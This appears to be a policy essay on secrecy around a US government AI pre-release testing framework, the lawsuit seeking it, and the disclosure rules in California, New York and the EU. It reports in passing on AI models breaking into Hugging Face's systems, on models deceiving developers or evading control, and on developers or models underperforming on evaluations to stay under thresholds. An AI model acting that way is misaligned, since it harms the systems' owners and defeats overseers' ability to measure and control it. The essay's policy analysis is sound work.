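On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished a framework for examining powerful AI models before release. It did not publish the framework, although officials had already discussed a draft with three of the companies whose models they would examine. The public doesn't know the terms on which the US government tests AI models, or what law it thinks allows the programme, whereas METR's readers at least knew the terms on which METR had worked at Anthropic.

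### The order of 2 June

The framework comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to create a secret test and a voluntary procedure to go with it.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, mainly how well they can hack. Officials also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are covered. The order creates no equivalent test for biological weapons or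 automated AI research.

Under the voluntary procedure, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who also get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. If the partners then had the model to themselves for a month, the public would get it about two months after the government did.

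The order directs officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning its score or which tasks it passed. The order doesn't require officials to tell the public anything.

It also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. But ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department issued Anthropic a directive based on export-control law and gave it ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide in response. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted. A company deciding whether to volunteer for testing would have had these events in mind.

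Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, reported in June that officials had also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had been the government's main AI testing unit. It was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government. The officials were reportedly worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

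### Who saw the framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went over the framework with a larger group of companies. The group included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), and Nvidia also sent staff, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

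Officials told the companies that they would not publish the framework. They also said they would hold a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

Even the companies that sent back edits to the draft may not have a copy of the framework. By September they were "essentially relying on memory", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on how the framework handles incidents. Relying on memory makes it hard for a company to follow the rules exactly, or to show later that an official departed from them.

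Outsiders know the framework's contents only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and only those with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national-security risk. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the government's review, the developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

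The exclusion of open models matters because an attacker can download one and run it without supervision. There may be good reasons for the exclusion, but the public could not have debated them without the leak.

### The lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four federal agencies for the framework. It also asked who was taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. It made the same requests about GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearing house through which companies and agencies coordinate the repair of software flaws. *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked that, if an agency could not release a whole document, it release the parts that could be separated out.

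Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, after receiving no records. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that the court should hurry because developers release new models every few weeks or months, and each one might pass through the secret process before outsiders could examine the rules. Congress was also about to decide whether to extend the legal protections that companies rely on when they share information with GOLD EAGLE.

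The White House science office made its first release within two weeks, sending 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything. The pages showed that the head of the office and the government's chief technology officer had been involved in the discussions, but little else.

The two sides then reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the documents it most wanted. But the government still refused to produce them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, replying for all four agencies, withheld every page it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index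 that came with the refusal:

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy required by another law), 5 (privileged government communications) |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

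The other law cited under Exemption 3 is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. For Exemption 4, the government explained that the lists of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists.

The index shows that the first message about trusted partners dates from five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were approving organisations for early access before they had final rules for choosing them. The only record the government identified as covering its legal authority is a draft written nine days before the president signed the order. The draft reportedly includes discussion with the Justice Department office that advises on what the president may lawfully do. A later, fuller legal analysis may exist, but the index does not list one.

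### Is the framework classified?

In August the framework seemed to be unclassified. By October the government was withholding it under Exemption 1, which applies only to information that officials have properly classified under an executive order.

The evidence from August that the framework was unclassified is weaker than some accounts suggest. The order describes the benchmarking process as classified but not the framework. When Axios asked about publication, a White House official replied that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". That strongly implies that the framework was unclassified, but the official was anonymous and did not say so outright. Protect Democracy treats the remark as an acknowledgement in its complaint, but says more cautiously in a memorandum filed the same day that the framework "appears to be unclassified".

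Protect Democracy argues that sharing the framework with companies suggests it is not classified. The sharing does make classification less likely, particularly since companies were invited to edit the document, but it does not settle the question, because officials can show classified material to company employees who have security clearances.

The August and October positions could both be accurate if officials classified the framework in between. President Obama's 2009 order on classification allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official takes responsibility and considers that document individually. The order also forbids them to classify information to hide a breach of the law or avoid embarrassment.

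It is also possible that only part of the framework is classified, such as a passage giving the threshold. The government would then normally have to release the rest, but it told Protect Democracy that it could not reasonably separate any releasable text. This is hard to believe of all seven pages, since the published order already lists what the framework is for, and repeating that list could hardly damage national security.

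The government may also have claimed too much. It has other grounds for withholding the text, but they have problems too. One part of Exemption 5 protects officials' discussions before they make a decision, but courts generally do not let an agency use it to hide a policy it has adopted. The government also invoked the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents, but that claim is harder to defend because the government showed the text to private companies.

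A judge could settle the matter by reading the seven pages in private, though American courts usually defer to the government on national security. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it had reviewed by 6 November.

### Three kinds of secret

The government is withholding at least three kinds of information about the framework, and publishing them would carry very different risks, though arguments about the framework often treat them as a single secret.

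| | Test items | Thresholds | Rules and legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it contains | The hacking tasks, answers and scoring tools | The level of ability at which a model is covered | Terms of access, participants, criteria for trusted partners, legal authority |
| Status under the June order | Classified | Classified | Not designated as classified |
| Misuse if published | Training or testing a hacking model, or preparing a model for the test | Keeping a model just under the line | Little, apart from security arrangements and perhaps partners' names |
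| What secrecy costs | Outsiders can't judge the quality of the test | Developers can't plan, and outsiders can't spot a borderline decision | Nobody outside can tell whether officials follow the rules |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test items. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed hacking benchmarks could help malicious people evaluate or improve their own systems. Publishing the NSA's tasks would also reveal any techniques or software flaws in them that only the agency knows about. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, which is partly why SecureBio withholds many of its virology questions.

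Protect Democracy does not dispute this. Its complaint states that it is not asking for the classified benchmarks or the thresholds.

Publishing a threshold is less dangerous, because knowing that the line is at 60 points out of 100 doesn't help anyone break into a computer. The main risk is that a developer would aim for 59. It might stop training early, or try less hard to bring out the model's full ability during the test. But secrecy is a poor defence against this, since the order lets officials share assessments with developers, who have a reason to game the threshold. A foreign government might also learn something about American defences from the level of hacking ability that worries the NSA.

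Keeping both the threshold and the scores secret makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose, with invented figures, that the threshold is 60, a model scores 58, and the test's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. If officials know nothing else about the model, there is about a 34% chance that its true ability is above the threshold. An outside scientist could reasonably call for a second test after seeing just the score, the threshold and the margin of error, but without them would know only that the model had gone on sale.

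The government could reduce this problem without publishing the number by describing the threshold in words, for instance as the ability to carry out a complete attack on a defended company network without human help. Anthropic's published policy defines its threshold for automated AI research in roughly this way. Developers and the public would then know what officials consider dangerous, but companies would still be unsure exactly how the NSA measures it.

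A hacker gains nothing from knowing the rules of the process, such as how long the government may keep a model, what a company must do to become a trusted partner, or which statute an agency is relying on. But a thief could use details of where the government stores models and who can access them, so those passages should stay secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

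It is harder to decide whether to publish the names of trusted partners. A list would show spies and criminals which organisations have early access to a powerful hacking model, and companies do not usually want to reveal their customers. But Anthropic named the launch partners of Project Glasswing, so naming partners cannot always be very dangerous. The government could name the partners that agree to it and publish the number and type of the others, along with the criteria for choosing partners.

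### The government's reasons

Officials have not published a full argument for keeping the framework secret. They claimed in their October letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", but the letter, as Bot Mutiny reports it, doesn't explain how describing a voluntary programme would do that.

The order and the way the programme works support a stronger argument for not publishing the framework. The government has no general power to make companies hand over unreleased models, and companies will be reluctant to volunteer them unless they trust officials with their secrets. Officials may also want to adjust the rules as models improve, without a public fight over every draft. Publishing an early version might lock them into terms that turn out badly.

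These points justify keeping what companies submit confidential, but they are a weaker reason to keep the terms of submission secret. Similarly, a bank's customers expect it to keep their accounts private and to publish its terms and conditions. The government can also change rules after publishing them, as the White House did when it replaced its policies on pathogen research several times. Even the health department's secretive review panel worked from published criteria.

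Flexibility also has a drawback. Unpublished rules are easy to change because outsiders can't object, and an official could apply them differently to two companies without either finding out.

### The critics' reasons

In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, a page on Protect Democracy's website, Allen (2026) says explicitly that advanced models should undergo rigorous testing, but objects to the secrecy, mainly because it leaves officials' power unchecked. Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and courts can't review decisions they can't identify. A company that officials exclude from early access can't learn why, and the public can't tell whether officials chose partners to protect hospitals and power stations or to reward friends.

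Nobody has produced public evidence of favouritism, but outsiders probably couldn't find any, because the partners' names and the criteria for choosing them are secret.

Several critics who normally want less regulation of AI made a similar complaint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called it a "black-boxed" framework whose decisions would come without explanation. "De facto licensing" goes further than the order, which rules out a compulsory licence, but it fairly describes how the programme might feel to a company that remembers the ninety-minute directive.

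Other critics were more concerned about competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy strengthens the largest companies, which had seen the rules, while smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out. Critics in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

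It is unclear how much the secrecy hurts smaller companies. Axios reports that many companies with less advanced systems will probably not be covered, and open models are excluded, so most small developers may never need to follow the rules. The disadvantage is more serious for a company approaching the threshold that wants to plan a release, or for one whose product depends on early access to another company's model. A security start-up that can't become a trusted partner may spend weeks competing against firms that already have the newest model.

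Secrecy could also undermine the programme. Semafor reports that some in the industry worry that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer, because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to. If so, the government would test fewer models than it intended, and would mainly miss those from the companies it knows least about.

The last worry is that nobody will catch officials' mistakes. Within about six weeks of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside evaluators had published long accounts of what went wrong, which other companies could use to check their own safeguards. Protect Democracy contrasts this with the government's framework, under which independent evaluators can't find out whether the government tests for the same failure. Axios reported in September that the framework had no procedure for companies to report publicly on real incidents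 that models cause before they are released.

This argument has some force even for someone who fully trusts the NSA. The agency knows a lot about hacking, but evaluating AI models is a young science, and competent people often get misleading results. SecureBio's experience with refusals and the confusion over two versions of Mythos Preview both came to light because people outside the original team could examine the scores. A secret test with the same faults could go uncorrected for years.

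### What Britain publishes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests unreleased models, depends on companies for access, and works closely with British intelligence agencies, yet it publishes a good deal. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes results from more than 30 models tested over about two years. The average model's success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from roughly one in ten in early 2024 to one in two. Companies can use this trend to decide how quickly to improve their defences, and the report doesn't include hacking tasks that attackers could copy.

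AISI has also become more willing to name models. In May 2024 it published results for five models identified only by colour, so readers could see that dangerous abilities varied but not which company's model had them. By April 2026 it was publishing its results for Claude Mythos Preview under the model's name. Because the model was named, governments and banks could use the results to judge Anthropic's claims about it.

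In its 2024 account of its approach to evaluations, the institute said it kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It also said it would publish only some of its results, leaving out companies' proprietary information and anything sensitive or related to national security. In practice, it describes a test's type and difficulty, the number of attempts and the success rate, but still keeps many of its own tasks private.

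Britain therefore protects its test items about as firmly as a classified benchmark requires, but publishes some of the results. Anthropic and OpenAI continued to give AISI access after it had published unflattering findings about their safeguards, which weakens the argument that a government must keep everything secret to get companies to cooperate.

The comparison is not quite fair to the United States, because AISI does not decide who may use a model. AISI's scores can embarrass a company, but an American score could also trigger a 30-day review and determine which customers get early access, so companies would have more reason to fight over its publication. But the public also has a stronger claim to know how officials reached a decision when its consequences are larger.

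The American government has published dangerous-capability results before. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and the British institute released joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including how well each model performed on hacking tasks. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements behind the American testing did not provide for public transparency. Publication therefore depended on the goodwill of officials and companies, and officials could stop it without breaking any promise to the public.

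AISI's readers also depend on its goodwill, because it chooses which results to publish. When it says nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found something alarming, found nothing of interest, or never tested the model. It could remove much of that doubt by listing the models it has tested, with a date for each and a note where it has withheld the results.

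## Laws that require developers to publish, and what they let them withhold

AISI publishes by choice, and until recently most AI developers did too. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws that require some publication. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for advanced models since 2 August 2026. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

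### Who must publish, and what

*California SB 53* (2025), which AGORA reproduces in full, covers developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities, what level of ability it considers dangerous, and what it does when a model reaches that level. When it deploys a new model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put these summaries in a system card.

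Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The definition has no minimum number of users, so a limited release such as Project Glasswing appears to count as deployment.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the model would have to contribute in one of three ways:

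- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law therefore doesn't seem to cover a model that helps a criminal hack if the criminal directs each step. Automated AI research isn't on the list either. The definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form without AI, which is similar to asking how much harm a model adds.

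New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53, including its size thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. It applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version requires somewhat more detail in the framework than SB 53 does, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add publication requirements later.

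The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Companies can comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), but the Code is voluntary and they may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

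The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers weapons, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. Its definition of hacking risk includes making attacks easier for malicious people, so it covers models that help criminals hack, which SB 53 seems to miss.

Under the Code, a company must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must contain all relevant evaluation results and explain how the testers ran and scored each test, what they did to bring out the model's full ability, and how the model compared with people. It must compare the risks with and without safeguards, and state what would invalidate the company's justification for the release. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

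This is close to what McCaslin and colleagues ask for in STREAM, except that the reader is an official. The public gets only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks".

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Framework, plus summaries of risk assessments and results at deployment | The same, with a more detailed framework | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary |
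| What only the regulator gets | Summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports | The same | Full framework and Model Report, incident reports |
| Grounds for withholding from the public | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Keeping safeguards and security effective, sensitive commercial information |
| Must the company explain what it withheld? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The Code doesn't require it |
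| Who has the original? | The company, for five years | The company, for five years | The AI Office, while the company keeps evaluation records for at least ten years |
| Who can take action? | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, through the AI Office |

### Redactions and summaries

The American laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, have stricter rules on redaction than the voluntary ones Anthropic applies to its risk reports. Anthropic's list of reasons for redacting is open-ended, but the laws allow a redaction only if it is "necessary" for a reason they list. The developer must also describe the "character and justification" of what it removed. A company that redacted a passage about a biology test, for example, would have to indicate whether it was protecting the public or a trade secret, unless doing so would itself reveal too much.

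But these rules apply only to redactions, and the laws require only summaries of test results. Suppose a developer writes, "We tested the model's knowledge of virology, and it scored below our threshold." The developer has left out the score, the threshold, the number of questions and whether the safeguards were on. It hasn't redacted anything, so it doesn't have to explain the omissions.

Both state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The ban might apply to a developer that used a bland sentence to hide an alarming result. It would be harder to apply to wording that is accurate but gives the wrong impression, such as Anthropic's statement that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research. The laws might not cover that statement at all, because they do not count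 faster research as a catastrophic risk in itself.

The larger difference between the two systems is who can compare the public version with the original. Under the Code, the AI Office automatically receives the original, with only the redactions that national-security law requires. In California and New York, the company keeps the original. An attorney general could presumably demand the original during an investigation or a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect an improper redaction, and the published version may not provide one.

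None of these rules lets an outsider force a company to justify a redaction. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue over what a company publishes, and the RAISE Act also gives private citizens no right to sue. A researcher who thinks a company has hidden too much can complain to officials, who may not act. The Code doesn't require the AI Office to tell the public whether it thought a company's removals were reasonable. Anthropic's voluntary policy is better in this respect because it calls for outside reviewers to publish an opinion on the redactions.

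### A dangerous biology result on an unreleased model

In April 2027, an imaginary company tests a new model that it plans to use only for its own research. The model crosses the company's threshold for expert-level help with biological weapons.

In California, people could read in the company's framework what it had promised to do in this situation, but they could not learn from it that the situation had arisen. The framework must cover models that only employees use, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out, but the company has to report a model's test results only when it deploys the model to someone outside the company.

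The company would have to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send this office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office would probably hear by July. It must restrict the summary to staff who need to know, and the public can't obtain it through a records request.

The office might not learn much from the summary. The company could conclude that the risk from internal use is low because its own researchers are unlikely to build a biological weapon and its security would stop thieves from stealing the model. That conclusion might be fair, but the law doesn't specify how much detail the summary needs, so the company could report it without giving the test result.

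California's legislators might not hear of it either. SB 53 expressly lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and other governments, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries about internal use. New York's office may share such summaries with other government bodies. From 2028 it must also produce an annual report, which can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It could use the report to tell state leaders that a developer had crossed a biology threshold, without naming the company.

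In the EU, the company would not have to give the AI Office a Model Report until it put the model on the market. The office might get some indication sooner, because a company must normally update the report on its most capable public model every six months and describe in general terms how more advanced models may differ. The company must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. But neither requirement clearly obliges the company to report that a particular internal model has crossed the threshold.

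| | California | New York | EU, under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, before release | A summary, probably within three months | A summary, on a schedule the office has agreed to | Perhaps a general indication |
| Regulator, on release | The same public summary as everyone else | The same public summary as everyone else | The full results, with samples |
| Public, before release | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
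| Public, on release | A summary of the result | A summary of the result | A general description of the result, where necessary |

California's regulator would therefore learn about the result earlier than the EU's, but in less detail. If the company never released the model, the public might never learn about the result under any of the three laws.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to publish assessments of their internal models, but late amendments removed that requirement, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. The enacted law's stated reason for the secrecy is that this information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

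The concern about public safety is reasonable, since news of an unusually dangerous model could lead people to try to steal it. But outsiders depend most on the company for information when they can't test the model themselves. Anthropic's risk reports cover some of its internal models, so at least one large developer thinks it can safely publish conclusions about them. SB 53 doesn't require a company to promise such reports, but a company that promised them in its framework would have a legal duty to produce them.

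### Compliance so far

The duty to publish results is the easiest part of the laws to satisfy, because leading developers were already publishing more than the laws require. Anthropic's September system card ran to more than two hundred pages, while a few careful paragraphs might have satisfied SB 53. The law matters more for companies that would otherwise publish nothing, and it limits how far the others can cut back. It would not have corrected most of the faults that Reed and colleagues found in developers' biology reports in 2025.

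*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

In the study, transparency is part of governance, the area with the widest gap between the median company and a combination of all companies' best practices. The median company scored 20% on governance, and the combination would have scored 75%. Most companies could therefore have promised much more by adopting practices that other companies already had.

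These scores need some caution because everyone who wrote the study works or worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies, and the criteria follow an earlier proposal by some of them. The study also measured what companies promised in writing, which may be more or less than what they do. It appeared just before SB 53 took effect, so it doesn't show how companies responded to the law.

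SB 53 lets the attorney general fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Commitments worded this way are hard to break, so the law gives a cautious legal department a reason to make the framework vaguer, which would also make it less useful to the public.

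Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. SB 53 should make this easier to spot, because a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The Code requires a log of changes, but the public may see only a summary of the framework.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, an early test of SB 53's rules on incidents. California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

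The law's definitions help to explain this. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls is reportable without such harm, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

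The Code would probably have applied to a similar break-in at a company that followed it. It requires companies to report to the AI Office within five days of discovering that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, but that report would be confidential. The public learned the details of the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI and outside evaluators chose to publish accounts of it.

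### Objections from safety advocates

Advocates of stricter rules complain mainly that nobody routinely checks whether companies tell the truth. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an American campaign group, argues that officials will have to rely on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. It quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, as saying it "does a little, not enough".

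Whistleblowers are a weak substitute for inspections, partly because SB 53's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that a published summary was misleading would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the protected group, and according to the Assembly committee's analysis, one of them removed contractors. Outside evaluators may know more than most employees about a model's test results, but they are usually not employees and so are not covered.

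New York's final law omits the whistleblower protections and outside audits that earlier versions had proposed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The state penalties are also small for companies of this size. California's legislature cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. A developer that expected to lose a major contract over an alarming test result might find it cheaper to withhold the result and risk California's fine, though being caught would also damage its reputation.

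Some supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence for better laws. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that premature rules could lock in bad policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. They think it is sensible to let companies design their own safety practices, provided that the companies disclose the evidence and officials can check it. But they conclude that California must strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The contributors know the institutions well but are not entirely independent of them. One has since joined the California office that receives companies' reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

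Their defence of SB 53 depends on someone being able to verify the summaries it collects. If nobody can check them, the summaries mainly show what companies are willing to write down.

### Objections from industry

Companies pushed for many of the limits that advocates dislike. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. In Europe, Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act's requirements.

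A more practical objection is that a company operating in all these places must follow several sets of rules for the same incident. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, while the Code's deadlines range from 2 to 15 days depending on the harm. A safety team trying to contain an incident could spend its first week working out which definitions apply. Under both state laws, officials can ease the problem by letting companies follow equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents. Neither law has a similar provision for the duty to publish test results, but this is less of a burden because the two states require nearly the same document.

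Developers can also object that reporting to a regulator is risky. The EU's AI Office will hold detailed results and sample outputs from many companies' most dangerous tests, so a single break-in could expose material that was previously spread across several well-guarded companies. California's office will hold much less, because it receives only summaries. The Code allows companies to send their reports through a secure channel, but a regulator that collects enough detail to check a safety claim must also be able to keep that detail secure.

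The trade-secret argument has less force against these laws than against METR's demands for openness at Anthropic. All three sets of rules let companies keep commercially sensitive material from the public, and none requires them to publish a training method. A company might dislike revealing that its model performed badly, but an embarrassing score isn't a trade secret just because it would interest competitors.

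### Proposals to change the rules

Lawmakers in both states have proposed the checks that their laws lack. In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill in May 2026 that would have third parties verify that developers comply (New York State Senate, 2026). In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker have introduced a bill to slow AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). It would require the five fastest-moving developers to produce monthly safety reports, with independent verification, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

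The federal proposals of autumn 2026 could strengthen or displace these state laws. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would override some state laws and would not require evaluators to have a licence. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so if Congress overrode its publication duties without replacing them, companies could again choose what to publish.

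Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. This would address ARI's complaint, because independent people would see the evidence behind a company's claims. It would help the public only if the evaluators could also publish their findings, which, as METR's experience shows, depends heavily on the terms they work under.

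The federal government may be able to override part of SB 53 without a new law. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a company tested a model under the unpublished White House framework and signed an agreement that barred it from disclosing the results, it could argue that it no longer had to summarise them for the public. Outsiders would find it hard to assess that argument without seeing the agreement.

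## Whether the H5N1 precedent fits AI, and who should decide

The laws in California, New York and the EU let the developer decide first what the public will see. Fouchier and Kawaoka had much less control over their H5N1 papers, because their funder, two journals and an advisory board had a say in publication. Whether AI needs a similar arrangement depends partly on how much an evaluation report resembles a paper on a contagious virus.

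### Attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to stop them. Attackers gain most if they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Each part of a publication has its own zone. A scientific insight mostly helps skilled people who had nearly found it. Code helps less skilled people, because experts could have written it from the description. A trained model's weights help people who can't afford to train one.

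Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new, if an effective defence exists, and if they can spread that defence easily. Software flaws meet all three conditions well, since a patch often takes only weeks to write and can reach users automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps someone make a bomb but not protect against one. For research on viruses, the benefit to defenders depends largely on whether scientists can develop a treatment in reasonable time, a point that Shevlane and Dafoe take from *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), by the biosecurity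 researchers Lewis, Millett and colleagues.

AI researchers had taken most of their ideas about disclosure from software security. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, and described the model's gradual release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Critics who wanted immediate publication used arguments from the same field. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison made publication look safer than it was, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can easily change. For example, criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and a company can't function if its staff distrust every familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

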